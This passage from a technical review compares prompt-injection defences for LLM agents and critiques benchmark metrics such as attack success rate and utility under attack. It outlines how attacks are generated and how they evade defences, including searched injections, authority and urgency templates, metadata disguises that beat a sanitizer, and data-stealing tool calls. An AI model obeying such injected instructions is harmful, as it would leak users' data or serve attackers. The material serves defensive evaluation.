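| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| Reward for the whole run | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| With reasoning checks | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
| With token scores | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

U_atk here counts every run that completes the user's task, including those that also serve the attacker. The plain reward alone produced most of the reduction in ASR, and the model completed only two fewer of the 97 benign tasks. The reasoning checks brought most of the further gain in U_atk, and the token scores added 1.2 points. The token scores also raised U by four tasks, which may be a real benefit but doesn't show that they corrected a tendency to abort.

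RETA also rewards the agent for reasoning, scoring each run as a whole rather than token by token. In a supervised version of this test, adding the reasoning cut the attack success rate (ASR) under a genetic search from 40.0% to 27.5% and raised U from 49.5% to 54.6%. The full method kept the ASR below 10% under each of six adaptive attacks, averaging 2.92% and 3.75% on its two target models.

Whether the password example passes the checks can depend on their wording. RETA requires each tool call to follow from the user's request alone, independently of any instructions in tool outputs. A strict judge could reject the search for a confirmation code, because the instruction to fetch it came from the password service. PIPETTE's version lets tool outputs supply the information for a goal the user has authorised, which fits the example better.

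### What PIPETTE recovered

The complete method brought the success rate of static attacks close to zero on all four models. The static results below are averages over five attacks on 420 AgentDojo cases, and U is measured on the 97 tasks without attacks. The last two columns cover the 40 hard cases and aren't comparable with the static columns, because the selection of those cases favoured tasks that the agent could complete under attack.

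| | Static ASR | Static U_atk | U | Genetic search ASR | Genetic search U_atk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% | – | – |
| with PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 33.0% | 40.2% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| with PIPETTE | 0.4% | 39.0% | 41.2% | 2.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.7% | 79.0% | 93.8% | 70.0% | 97.5% |
| with PIPETTE | 0.5% | 81.2% | 92.8% | 5.0% | 90.0% |
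| gpt-oss-20b | 47.3% | 25.0% | 50.5% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| with PIPETTE | 2.2% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 10.0% | 82.5% |

TAP did worse than the genetic search, succeeding against the defended models in at most 5% of cases.

On Qwen3.6-27B under the genetic search, the defended model completed the user's task without serving the attacker in at least 85.0% of cases. The undefended model did so in at most 30.0%, because it did what the attacker wanted in 70.0%. U_atk still fell from 97.5% to 90.0% with the defense, but it also counts cases where the model completes the user's task and serves the attacker.

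The result for gpt-oss-20b is less encouraging. The static ASR fell by 45 points, but U_atk hardly changed, even though the model could still complete about half of its tasks when there was no attack. The share of attacked runs that completed neither task rose from at most 52.7% before training to at least 73.6% after it. These rates can't show whether the agent aborted or failed in some other way, but they are what one would expect from aborting.

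### Searching during training

In PIPETTE, the attacker practises against a frozen model, so a strategy that works once will keep working. SecPO's adversarial training attacks the latest version of the model at every training step. If the model has learned to resist a strategy, the search has to find another. The search may therefore produce somewhat varied attacks without a special reward for variety, though this is an inference, and the SecPO experiments did not measure it.

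Chen and colleagues generate injections with a search method called PAIR. For each training example, they start eight searches from different templates, such as claims of authority or appeals to urgency. One language model writes the injections, the model in training responds, and a third model scores the response from 1 to 10 and suggests improvements. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts across the eight searches, the highest-scoring injection goes into the training example, whether or not it worked. For all 19,157 examples, this comes to about 4.6 million attempts.

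He and colleagues consider search impractical for building large training sets of agent tasks, because each attempt requires running the whole task. SecPO avoids these full runs by searching for injections on single questions. Training Llama-3.1-8B this way took 18 hours on 16 GPUs. Chen and colleagues then reused the saved injections to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B without a new search.

The experiments varied the strength of the attacks and the SecPO loss one at a time to separate their effects. The SecPO loss compares the model with its own behaviour on clean inputs. The tests used SEP, the benchmark of single prompts, with up to 800 attempts per case for the two searches and 10 for PISmith.

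| | Fixed templates, DPO | Searched attacks, DPO | Searched attacks, SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | |
| Genetic search | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| **Qwen3.6-27B** | | | |
| Genetic search | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

Training on stronger attacks lowered the ASR by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and the new loss lowered it by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. Both ends of the first range come from Qwen, which was trained on attacks written for Llama. This training lowered its ASR by a factor of 14.5 against PISmith but only 1.5 against the genetic search, where the new loss made the larger difference.

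The second range measures what the loss adds when the training attacks are strong, not when they are fixed templates. The loss also didn't help against every attack. Under one that used Llama's internals to imitate its delimiters, the ASR rose from 9.7% with DPO to 10.6% with SecPO.

The same comparison is incomplete for agents because both losses reached 0% ASR on AgentDojo's static attacks after training on searched injections. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of the training attacks by training Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD twice, changing only the injections. On DTaP-Bench, the harder set of agent tasks, the searched injections lowered the ASR from 48.4% to 15.5% and raised U_atk from 70.4% to 74.1%.

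A mathematically strong attack isn't always useful for training. The researchers also tried optimising a few vectors inside the model's input, which is faster than searching for text. Llama trained this way had an ASR of 2.2% to 7.0% under static attacks, compared with 1.8% when trained on plain templates. In one version, the model's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro was 25.9%, down from 46.5% for the undefended model. Training against text worked better, and real attackers can only write text.

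### Gemini and unfamiliar tools

Shi and colleagues at Google ran automated attackers against Gemini 2.0 and used what they learned in the adversarial fine-tuning of Gemini 2.5, a commercial model. They tuned each injection on a set of invented private details and user conversations, because an outsider wouldn't know the real ones. An attack succeeded if the model made a specified tool call containing the private information. They wanted injections that would work on many users at once, since this kind of attack takes the fewest resources to carry out at scale. As training data, such attacks may have the weakness that PIPETTE identified, because the search selects injections that work across many users and conversations.

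Shi and colleagues report that adversarial training can make a model harder to attack "without noticeable degradations in model performance on other tasks", contrary to a common view among researchers. They add that it improves resistance to known attacks and that no developer can list every possible attack.

PIPETTE and SecPO give more specific evidence on whether the resistance carries over to unfamiliar tools. PIPETTE trained only on AgentDyn, which extends AgentDojo and shares its email, calendar, banking and file tools, so its AgentDojo results test new tasks more than new tools. Agent Security Bench is a better check because it is a separate benchmark with its own attack tools. There, PIPETTE lowered the average static ASR on Qwen3.6-27B from 21.4% to 0.6% and raised U_atk from 68.3% to 87.5%. On gpt-oss-20b, the ASR fell from 22.3% to 1.8%, but U_atk was again unchanged, at about 52%.

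SecPO's training examples contain no tools, yet the defended Qwen3.6-27B resisted most injections in DTaP-Bench tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to customer service. The ASR fell from 50.8% to 7.6%, and U_atk rose from 65.8% to 74.5%. Attacks succeeded in 140 of the 1,838 cases, and in 75 of these the agent also finished the user's task. If those 75 runs were not counted as completed tasks, U_atk would still be about 70%. The resistance also extended to instructions written on images. Up to 1,600 adaptive attempts per case never succeeded against the SecPO model, while attacks on the undefended model succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the attacker's goal.

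## Measuring what the agent still accomplishes after an injection

PIPETTE cut the ASR of gpt-oss-20b by 45 points without raising its U_atk, and a reader can't tell why from those two rates alone. Each attacked run has a result for the user, which U_atk measures, and a result for the attacker, which ASR measures. Dhouib and colleagues define a perfect defence by how often the two results occur together but publish only the separate rates, so readers have to work out what these imply about the combinations.

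### Four ways an attacked run can end

In the password example, the combinations are these:

| Outcome | What happened | Share of runs | Counts towards U_atk | Counts towards ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's task only | Password changed, inbox private | *a* | Yes | No |
| Both tasks | Password changed, inbox forwarded | *b* | Depends on the definition | Yes |
| Attacker's task only | Old password kept, inbox forwarded | *c* | No | Yes |
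| Neither task | Old password kept, inbox private | *d* | No | No |

If U_atk counts every run that completes the user's task, then

$$U_{\text{atk}} = a+b, \qquad \text{ASR} = b+c, \qquad a+b+c+d = 100\%$$

These are three equations with four unknowns, so the published rates limit the shares but don't determine them. The share *b* can't be more than the smaller of U_atk and ASR, or less than U_atk + ASR − 100%.

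The user wants *a* to be high. The share *d* includes every failure that leaves the inbox private, from refusals to garbled calls, and these failures would satisfy an attacker who only wants to disrupt the user's work. Debenedetti and colleagues tested several injections meant only to make GPT-4o stop working. None spoiled the user's task more often than their ordinary attack, which had a goal other than disruption.

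### What AgentDojo counts as success

AgentDojo's written definition of utility under attack excludes runs with "adversarial side effects", so it should count *a* and leave out *b*. It should also leave out a run in which the agent finishes the user's task and books the attacker's expensive hotel but never emails the personal details. That run wouldn't count towards the ASR either, because the attacker's goal was only half met. Under this definition, the sum of U_atk and ASR cannot exceed 100%.

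The code examples in the AgentDojo paper don't show how the benchmark enforces this. Each user task has a utility function that checks whether the agent solved it, and each attacker's goal has a separate security function. The utility function receives the state of the simulated environment before and after the run, so a task's designer could make it reject an unexpected outgoing email. But the printed example omits the function's body, and no example combines the results of the two checks.

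The paper's GPT-4o figures probably don't settle which definition it used, because the ASR that would do so looks like a misprint. For the strongest of four attack prompts, the paper gives an ASR of 57.7% and says the user's task fails in 49.9% of cases, which implies a U_atk of 50.1%. The ASR and U_atk add up to 107.8%, which the written definition rules out. But the main results give an ASR of 47.69% for the same model and attack. An attacker who picks the best of the four prompts for each case reaches only 57.55%, and no single prompt can exceed that rate. With an ASR of 47.7%, the sum is 97.8%, which fits either definition.

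Later work has mostly dropped the clause about side effects. Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for language models, has its own version of the benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, and defines utility under attack as the share of tasks solved when injections are present. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) uses the same definition to evaluate a defence that passes on only the data an agent needs from each tool output. Dhouib and colleagues also use it, and for their undefended Gemma, utility under attack and attack success rate add up to 103.5%.

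The choice of definition matters most for undefended models, because *b* can't be larger than the ASR. For a model with an ASR of 1%, the two versions of U_atk differ by at most one point, but for the undefended Gemma they could differ by as much as 39.5 points. Counting user success alone can therefore raise the undefended model's score a lot by including runs in which the attack also succeeded, which makes a defence look less helpful than it is.

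### Gemma's results on AgentDojo

The first three columns below are Dhouib and colleagues' rates. The last two follow from the limits on *b*.

| | U | U_atk | ASR | User's task only | Neither task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% | 24.5–60.5% | 0–36.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 84.5% | 42.9% | 16.1% | 26.8–42.9% | 41.0–57.1% |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% | 73.7–74.8% | 24.1–25.2% |
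| RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% | 79.5–80.5% | 18.5–19.5% |

RAISED increased U_atk by 16.5 points, but the share of runs in which the agent completed the user's task and not the attacker's rose by at least 19 points, from at most 60.5% to at least 79.5%. The increase in that share could be much larger, because AgentDojo's standard attack doesn't require the agent to abandon the user's task, and many undefended runs may have completed both tasks.

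U_atk alone does not show whether PromptGuard 2 helps the user. The filter replaces any tool output that it flags with a short notice, which can remove information the agent needs. It lowered U_atk by 21.1 points, but the share of runs that completed only the user's task may have fallen by as much as 33.7 points or risen by as much as 18.4. If most of the runs that no longer completed the user's task had also completed the attacker's, the filter helped the user. The filter did increase the share of runs that completed neither task, from at most 36.0% to at least 41.0%.

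An evaluation could remove this uncertainty by publishing the four shares. The benchmark already checks both tasks at the end of each run, so this would only require counting the two results together.

### How much of the lost work comes back

To measure restored capability, one can compare the tasks that a defence recovers with the tasks that the attack took away:

$$\text{share regained} = \frac{U_{\text{atk}}^{\text{defended}} - U_{\text{atk}}^{\text{undefended}}}{U^{\text{undefended}} - U_{\text{atk}}^{\text{undefended}}}$$

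The share of lost task completion that a defense recovers is 0% if the defended model completes no more tasks under attack than the undefended one, and 100% if it completes as many as the undefended model did without an attack. Dhouib and colleagues don't report this share, but it can be calculated from their rates. On AgentDojo, injections lowered the undefended Gemma's task completion from 84.5% to 64.0%, a drop of 20.5 points. SecAlign++ recovered 10.8 of those points, or 53%, and RAISED recovered 16.5, or 80%. PromptGuard 2 has a share of −103% because it lowered task completion by about as much again as the attack had.

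Dhouib and colleagues also tested the 30-billion-parameter model Nemotron and Qwen3.8-27B, which resists most injections without defensive training. They used AgentDyn as well as AgentDojo.

| | Undefended U | Undefended U_atk | SecAlign++ U_atk | Share regained | RAISED U_atk | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, AgentDojo | 84.5% | 64.0% | 74.8% | 53% | 80.5% | 80% |
| Gemma, AgentDyn | 61.7% | 55.5% | 46.2% | −150% | 55.5% | 0% |
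| Nemotron, AgentDojo | 48.5% | 39.9% | 47.7% | 91% | 46.4% | 76% |
| Nemotron, AgentDyn | 25.0% | 19.6% | 20.7% | 20% | 25.4% | 107% |
| Qwen, AgentDojo | 88.7% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 48% | 84.1% | 47% |
| Qwen, AgentDyn | 66.7% | 64.8% | 67.0% | 116% | 65.1% | 16% |

On AgentDyn, RAISED lowered Gemma's ASR from 53.4% to 1.6%, while U_atk stayed at 55.5%. The undefended model already completed most of the tasks it could do without an attack, but it also completed the attacker's task in about half of its runs. Its two rates add up to 108.9%, so at least 8.9% of its runs completed both tasks. At most 46.6% completed only the user's task, compared with at least 53.9% after RAISED. U_atk doesn't reflect this gain of at least 7.3 points.

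SecAlign++ lowered the ASR to 1.0% on the same tasks but also lowered U_atk to 46.2%. Between 45.2% and 46.2% of its runs therefore completed only the user's task, which is at worst 1.4 points below the undefended model's rate and possibly far above it. Someone worried mainly about stolen data could reasonably prefer SecAlign++ to no defence, but someone who needs the work done would prefer RAISED.

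The share regained is unreliable when the attack did little damage. On AgentDyn, Gemma lost only 6.2 points, and Qwen lost 1.9, which is about one of the benchmark's 60 tasks. Dividing by such a small number turns ordinary variation into shares of −150% or 116%. The damage also depends on the choice of attack. The strongest prompt that Debenedetti and colleagues tried on GPT-4o lowered the user's utility by 19 points, but the other three lowered it by only 0.5 to 2.2 points. With one of those three, even a perfect defence would have had almost nothing to restore, so a U_atk close to U would not have shown that the defence worked.

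The Qwen results also show that training isn't always the best way to recover lost tasks. Spotlighting, which marks tool outputs and tells the model not to obey instructions inside them, reached a U_atk of 85.4% and an ASR of 0.9% on AgentDojo, at least as good as either trained defence. On Gemma, spotlighting lowered U_atk to 55.8% and raised the ASR to 43.9%.

### Ratios that reward a weaker agent

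A simpler measure divides a model's utility under attack by its own benign utility, which gives the share of its ordinary usefulness that it keeps under attack. The table compares this measure with a version that always divides by the undefended Gemma's benign utility.

| | U_atk / own U, AgentDojo | U_atk / own U, AgentDyn | U_atk / undefended U, AgentDojo | U_atk / undefended U, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
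| Undefended | 75.7% | 90.0% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 50.8% | 56.8% | 50.8% | 55.3% |
| SecAlign++ | 96.8% | 101.3% | 88.5% | 74.9% |
| RAISED | 96.4% | 92.5% | 95.3% | 90.0% |

By the first measure, SecAlign++ scores higher than RAISED on both benchmarks and appears perfect on AgentDyn. This is because defensive training lowered its benign utility there from 61.7% to 45.6%, so an attack had less utility to reduce. A model that completed one task in ten, with or without an attack, would also score 100%. Dividing by the undefended model's utility instead removes this advantage, and SecAlign++ drops to 74.9%.

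The first ratio measures how much difference the injection still makes to the defended model, which is part of robustness. But equal totals don't prove that the attack made no difference, since a model could fail five tasks that it had completed without the injection and complete five others that it had failed. Detecting this requires comparing results on the same task with and without the injection, ideally over several attempts, because an agent's results also vary by chance.

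Yu and colleagues argue that defences with a high U_atk often have a high ASR too, so neither figure alone is enough to choose between them. They propose dividing the ASR by U_atk to get a ratio called Risk, which estimates how many attacks succeed for every 100 user tasks completed. For Gemma on AgentDojo, Risk is 61.7% without a defence, 37.5% with PromptGuard 2, 1.5% with SecAlign++ and 1.2% with RAISED.

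Once the ASR is close to zero, Risk depends little on usefulness. An agent that completed a single task and never obeyed an attacker would have a Risk of zero. On AgentDyn, Risk is 2.2% for SecAlign++ and 2.9% for RAISED, so SecAlign++ looks better although its task completion rate is 9.3 points lower. The ranking depends entirely on ASRs of 1.0% and 1.6%, a difference smaller than the variation between RAISED's training runs.

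### When the agent simply gets better at its job

The opposite problem is that U_atk can rise because the agent has improved at tasks in general. Debenedetti and colleagues' results include a clear case that involves no training, a defence called prompt sandwiching that repeats the user's request after every tool output. GPT-4o's U_atk rose from 50.0% to 67.3%, but its benign utility rose almost as much, from 69.0% to 85.5%, presumably because the reminder kept the model on task. The attack lowered utility by 19.0 points without the defence and by 18.3 points with it.

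A gain in U_atk can be split into these two parts. If *L* is the utility that an attack costs a model, so that *L* = U − U_atk, then

$$U_{\text{atk}}^{\text{def}} - U_{\text{atk}}^{\text{undef}} = \big(U^{\text{def}}-U^{\text{undef}}\big) + \big(L^{\text{undef}}-L^{\text{def}}\big)$$

The first part is the change in benign utility, and the second is the reduction in what the attack costs.

| | Change in U_atk | From benign utility | From a smaller loss under attack |
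|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, request repeated, AgentDojo | +17.2 | +16.5 | +0.7 |
| Gemma, SecAlign++, AgentDojo | +10.8 | −7.2 | +18.0 |
| Gemma, RAISED, AgentDojo | +16.5 | −1.0 | +17.5 |
| Gemma, SecAlign++, AgentDyn | −9.3 | −16.1 | +6.8 |
| Gemma, RAISED, AgentDyn | 0.0 | −1.7 | +1.7 |
| Nemotron, SecAlign++, AgentDojo | +7.8 | +1.7 | +6.1 |
| Nemotron, RAISED, AgentDojo | +6.5 | +1.7 | +4.8 |

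On AgentDojo, the two trained defences reduced Gemma's loss under attack by almost the same amount. RAISED's higher U_atk comes from preserving benign utility.

The GPT-4o result also shows that a lower ASR doesn't necessarily mean a smaller loss for the user. Repeating the request lowered the ASR to 27.8%, about 20 points below the undefended rate in the paper's main results, but the attack still reduced the user's task completion rate by nearly as much as before. With the defense, some runs that would have completed both the user's and the attacker's tasks may have completed only the user's, but the published rates aren't enough to confirm this.

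The split assumes that a model with higher benign utility would lose the same number of points to an attack. Under that assumption, higher benign utility accounts for 24.7 points, or about two-thirds, of the 36.1-point gain for the 70-billion-parameter Llama trained with SecAlign++. If the model would instead lose the same proportion of its utility, the share is about half. Neither assumption is obviously right, so the split is only a rough guide.

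Benign utility on one benchmark also does not fully measure whether an agent has improved at using tools. Dhouib and colleagues ran five more tests with no injections. ToolTalk and BFCL test tool use in conversations, and WorkBench tests office tasks. MMT-Bench gives the agent a series of related missions, and AsyncTool delays the tools' replies.

| | ToolTalk | BFCL | WorkBench | MMT-Bench | AsyncTool |
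|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 65.4 | 57.0 | 55.9 | 53.0 | 52.7 |
| with SecAlign++ | 67.1 | 56.0 | 66.0 | 55.0 | 54.0 |
| with RAISED | 68.8 | 57.2 | 61.5 | 52.7 | 53.5 |
| Nemotron | 46.2 | 30.0 | 21.3 | 43.7 | 37.0 |
| with SecAlign++ | 43.2 | 33.0 | 21.4 | 43.4 | 34.5 |
| with RAISED | 42.7 | 32.8 | 20.5 | 43.4 | 35.7 |
| Qwen | 66.7 | 50.0 | 83.0 | 50.5 | 68.1 |
| with SecAlign++ | 65.4 | 49.3 | 84.0 | 47.9 | 68.7 |
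| with RAISED | 66.2 | 50.0 | 83.1 | 51.2 | 67.8 |

Gemma's WorkBench score changed the most, rising 10.1 points with SecAlign++ and 5.6 with RAISED. No other score moved by more than 3.5 points in either direction, and most of the rest moved by three or less.

The WorkBench gain makes the AgentDojo results harder to interpret. SecAlign++ lowered Gemma's benign utility on AgentDojo by 7.2 points, but this could be the net effect of better tool use and a greater reluctance to act on tool outputs. If so, better tool use would account for some of the tasks Gemma completed under attack, even though the first part of the split is negative. The same could be true of RAISED on a smaller scale.

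Such effects depend on the test. Prompt sandwiching, for example, helped GPT-4o on AgentDojo, where each run has a single request, but cut Gemma's BFCL score from 57.0 to 33.0. Dhouib and colleagues' version repeats the original task after every tool output, which probably hurts when the user's requests change mid-conversation.

### A control trained without injections

Researchers can separate better tool use from resistance directly by training another copy of the model on the same runs, for the same number of steps, with the injections left out. They would then test the undefended model, this control and the defended model under the same attacks. If the control reached a U_atk of 70.0% on AgentDojo with an ASR still near 40%, 6.0 points of RAISED's 16.5-point gain would come from practice with tools and the other 10.5 from training on injections.

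Dhouib and colleagues did not train such a model. They varied the loss, the source of the runs and the kinds of task, but they trained every version on data that included injections.

The control is straightforward for supervised training, because the loss pushes the model towards the recorded actions whether or not an injection is present. Any improvement in the control would come from the runs themselves. DPO needs some adjustment, since removing the injection also removes the instruction that the rejected answer obeys. The closest control would probably be supervised training on the preferred answers alone.

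For RAISED, a control without injections would be almost useless. The student already matches its teacher on clean runs, so training on those alone would barely change the undefended model. The increase in Gemma's WorkBench score must therefore have come from the half of the examples that contained injections.

A more useful control for RAISED would replace the injections with harmless text, such as a paragraph from a newsletter, and train the student to ignore it. This would give the student something to learn without showing it an attack. If the control's U_atk rose nearly as much as RAISED's, the benefit would come largely from learning to continue a task despite irrelevant text. If only RAISED's rose, the evidence that the student had learned to resist attackers would be much stronger.

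### Seeds, tasks and intervals

Dhouib and colleagues trained SecAlign++ and RAISED three times each with different random seeds and reported averages and standard deviations. On AgentDojo, Gemma's U_atk was 74.8% ± 0.7 with SecAlign++ and 80.5% ± 0.5 with RAISED. If variation between training runs were the only source of error, a 95% interval for the 5.7-point difference would be roughly 4.3 to 7.1 points, so that variation is unlikely to explain the difference.

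An average over three models can hide a bad one. RAISED's ASR for Gemma on AgentDyn was 1.6% ± 1.8, compared with 1.0% ± 0.1 for SecAlign++. Because an ASR can't be negative, RAISED's large deviation means that at least one of its three models had an ASR of about 3.5% or more. A developer releases only one model and would want to test that one.

Variation across seeds doesn't measure how the results would change with a different set of tasks. The undefended model attempted each of 97 tasks once and completed 82, for a benign utility of 84.5%. If it had completed 80, the share regained would be 89% instead of 80% for RAISED and 58% instead of 53% for SecAlign++. If it had completed 84, the shares would be 73% and 48%. RAISED stays ahead in both cases, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact shares.

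There are more attacked runs, but many of them repeat the same user task with a different attacker's goal. The original AgentDojo has 629 such cases. Dhouib and colleagues must have used a different number, because no whole number of successes out of 629 rounds to 64.0% (402 gives 63.9% and 403 gives 64.1%). They probably used a later version, in which the office suite has 14 attacker's goals instead of six, which would make 949 cases.

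The 95% interval around the undefended model's U_atk is somewhere between about ±3 and ±10 points. It would be about ±3 if all 949 cases were independent, and closer to ±10 if every attack on a given task had the same result, since there would then effectively be only 97 cases. Differences between models are more certain than these intervals suggest, because all the models face the same tasks, but calculating how much more certain requires the results for each case.

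Debenedetti and colleagues' intervals have this problem even for runs without attacks. They report GPT-4o's benign utility as 69.0% ± 3.6, which matches 434 successes in 629 cases. But without an attack there are only 97 distinct tasks, and repeating each result for every attacker's goal adds no information. An interval based on 97 tasks would be ±9.2 percentage points.

One advantage of their way of counting is that each task has the same weight in U as in U_atk. Dhouib and colleagues' U counts every task once, while their U_atk counts each task once per attacker's goal. In the later version, office tasks would make up 41% of U but 59% of U_atk. A model that was weak at office tasks would therefore have a lower U_atk than U even if injections had no effect. This could explain part of the three points that RAISED still appears to lose under attack, and it could make the undefended model's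 measured loss of 20.5 points too high or too low.

Changes to the benchmark also make it risky to compare results across papers. A modified version, *agentdojo inspect*, fixes errors in the tasks, removes some low-quality ones and adds attacks that steal data in bulk. The main version now includes most of the fixes and the new attacks. For GPT-4o, Inspect Evals reports a benign utility of 68.8% and a U_atk of 49.4%, both within a point of the original results, but an ASR of 31.4% instead of 47.7%. The same undefended model thus looks 16 points more secure against nominally the same attack, a larger improvement than some defences achieve.

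## Agent benchmarks and what each can tell apart

GPT-4o's attack success rate (ASR) differed by 16 points between two versions of AgentDojo, so a score depends on the test as well as the model. Ideally, a test suite for defended agents would determine four things, but no current suite does all four well. In the password example, they are whether the agent forwarded the inbox, whether it changed the password, whether it acted on the password service's message, and whether a better score after training reflects resistance to the stranger or greater skill with tools.

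### One planted tool output

InjecAgent has the simplest design. The model receives a user's request, a tool call that the benchmark has already made, and the tool's output with an injection inside. Some injections are meant to harm the user directly and others to steal private data. The attack succeeds if the model calls the attacker's tool. Because all tool outputs are fixed in advance, the agent has no working mailbox or account in which to finish the user's task, so InjecAgent has no utility score.

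*Indirect Prompt Injections*, a critique of agent benchmarks that also proposes a defence, includes results for a detector that looks like an improvement on InjecAgent but makes the agent much less useful on τ-bench, a set of conversational tasks that require tools. The detector, which screens tool outputs, lowered GPT-4o's ASR on InjecAgent from 8.3% to 3.1%, and from 3.8% to 0% on the suite's "enhanced" attacks. On τ-bench, it cut GPT-4o's benign utility (U) from 51.7% to 6.9%.

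InjecAgent also leaves strong models little room to improve. Even without a defence, GPT-4o followed few of the injections, and it followed the enhanced ones less often than the basic ones, perhaps because the enhanced ones look more suspicious. The suite is still informative for weaker models, such as the undefended Llama-3.3-70B, which followed more than half of the injections.

### A simulated world with a final state

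AgentDojo lets the agent choose its own tool calls and see their consequences. Debenedetti and colleagues built four environments: a bank, a travel agency, a Slack team, and an office workspace with email, a calendar and a cloud drive. Each contains invented data that the tools can read and change. If the agent sends an email in its third step, the email is still in the outbox at the end. User tasks take up to 18 tool calls.

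The designers marked the places where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an incoming email. They also recorded a correct sequence of tool calls for each user task, so that the injection goes into an output the agent will read. They then paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment. The original version has 40 office tasks with six goals, 21 Slack tasks with five, 20 travel tasks with seven and 16 banking tasks with nine, for a total of 629 cases.

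AgentDojo uses separate programs to check the user's task and the attacker's goal, so its results can distinguish a hijacked agent from one that has merely stopped working. But some of its checks are faulty. In several cases, the injection replaces information that the task requires, as with the overwritten bill, so the agent fails the task however well it resists the injection. Other checks are too strict. In one Slack task, the agent must summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague. The program requires exactly one new message in the colleague's inbox, so an agent that sends the right summary still fails if it then sends a second message.

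The critique moved the injections and rewrote the checks to look for the right content. GPT-4o's utility under attack (U_atk) with no defence then rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. It describes this as an improvement of more than 18%, which is relative; the absolute gain is 11.3 percentage points. By comparison, training with RAISED increased Gemma's U_atk by 16.5 points.

The repair makes the scores more accurate, but it also changes what they mean. AgentDojo's written definition of U_atk rules out side effects such as a second message sent on the attacker's behalf, so the strict count did enforce the definition in this task, though crudely. The revised check moves the benchmark towards counting every run that completes the user's task.

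AgentDojo's standard attacks have also become easy to stop. The critique's own defence, the Sanitizer, uses a second language model to rewrite each tool output without suspicious instructions, and it brought GPT-4o's ASR to 0%. The researchers then tried seven fixed templates that disguise the injection as trustworthy metadata. These succeeded in 12.5% of the Slack cases, and an attacker that adapted to the defence brought the total to 30%. A score of 0% on the standard attacks therefore doesn't show whether a defence stops most attacks or only recognises a familiar format.

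### Counting tool calls instead of results

In Agent Security Bench (ASB), the agent must divide each user request into two sub-tasks and choose tools for each. The benchmark runs the tools and returns their combined outputs to the agent. Some of the available tools belong to the attacker, and the attack succeeds if the agent calls one of them.

However, ASB adds an attacker's tool to the tools selected for each sub-task, even if the agent didn't choose it. In the critique's test, GPT-4o chose freely from the full collection, which still included the attacker's tools, and its ASR fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. Most of the original successes thus came from ASB adding the tool itself. Some of the attacker's tools are also harmless, yet ASB counts any call to them as a successful attack.

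ASB's utility score is also unreliable. The benchmark's tools take no arguments and always return the same text, so it can only check whether the agent called the expected tools. An agent that checks a bank balance after making a payment scores the same as one that checks it before. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model got a perfect utility score by calling every available tool at every step.

According to the critique, ASB also sets utility to zero whenever the agent calls an attacker's tool. Any drop in ASR would then raise U_atk, even if the agent did no more of the user's work. PIPETTE's results on Qwen3.6-27B fit this pattern, since its ASR on ASB fell by 20.8 points and its U_atk rose by 19.2. But at least one published result can't have been scored this way. The critique reports 68.8% for both the U_atk and the ASR of an undefended GPT-4o, and under this rule the two rates couldn't add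 up to more than 100%. Without knowing which scoring a study used, one can't tell whether a rise in U_atk on ASB means the agent did more of the user's work.

The researchers advise against using InjecAgent or ASB in future evaluations and recommend their revised AgentDojo. They have some stake in this conclusion, because the flaws also explain much of their own defence's remaining attack success rate on ASB. But they released the corrected versions, so others can check them.

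### Directions the agent should follow

A model that ignores every instruction in tool outputs, including legitimate ones, can still do well on many AgentDojo tasks because the user's request often contains the whole plan. AgentDyn addresses this with 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. In these tasks, the agent has to revise its plan as it works, using directions it finds in tool outputs. Like AgentDojo, AgentDyn plants injections in tool outputs and uses a program to check whether the attacker's goal was met.

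The difference between the two suites can be large. Supervised training on the Glaive conversations lowered Gemma's benign utility by 11.3 points on AgentDojo but by 44.2 points on AgentDyn. AgentDojo results alone would have made the training look like a strong defence with a moderate loss of utility.

A low score on AgentDyn doesn't prove that the agent ignored useful directions in tool outputs, because the tasks are harder in other ways too. Even the undefended Gemma completed a smaller share of them than of AgentDojo's. A better test would run each task twice, once with the missing step in a tool output and once with the same step in the user's request. An agent that failed only the first version would be ignoring useful directions. AgentDyn is also so small that one task changes the score by 1.7 points, and it isn't an independent test for PIPETTE, whose training tasks all come from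 it.

DTaP-Bench, the harder set of agent tasks on which Chen and colleagues tested SecPO, includes strong injections written in advance. It is useful mainly because it still reveals weaknesses in models that AgentDojo's static attacks no longer break, such as the defended Qwen3.6-27B.

Few studies report how many of the successful attacks left the user's task complete, but Chen and colleagues do, so we can calculate how often each of the four outcomes occurred for this model. It completed only the user's task in about 70% of cases, both tasks in 4%, only the attacker's in 4% and neither in 22%. The 22% is nearly three times the ASR and may reflect hard tasks, aborted runs or both. Distinguishing these explanations would require the same model's results on the same tasks without injections.

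### What happens when the cases change

A defended model may also have learned to resist the kind of attack that a benchmark contains. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classified the attacks in nine benchmarks by nine properties, each with two possible values. Most attacks were in plain view and plain language, arrived in one piece, took effect unconditionally and made no lasting change to the agent. The nine properties form 36 pairs, each with four possible combinations of values, and 19 of these 144 combinations appeared in no benchmark. The number of cases in a suite is therefore a poor measure of how many kinds of attack it covers.

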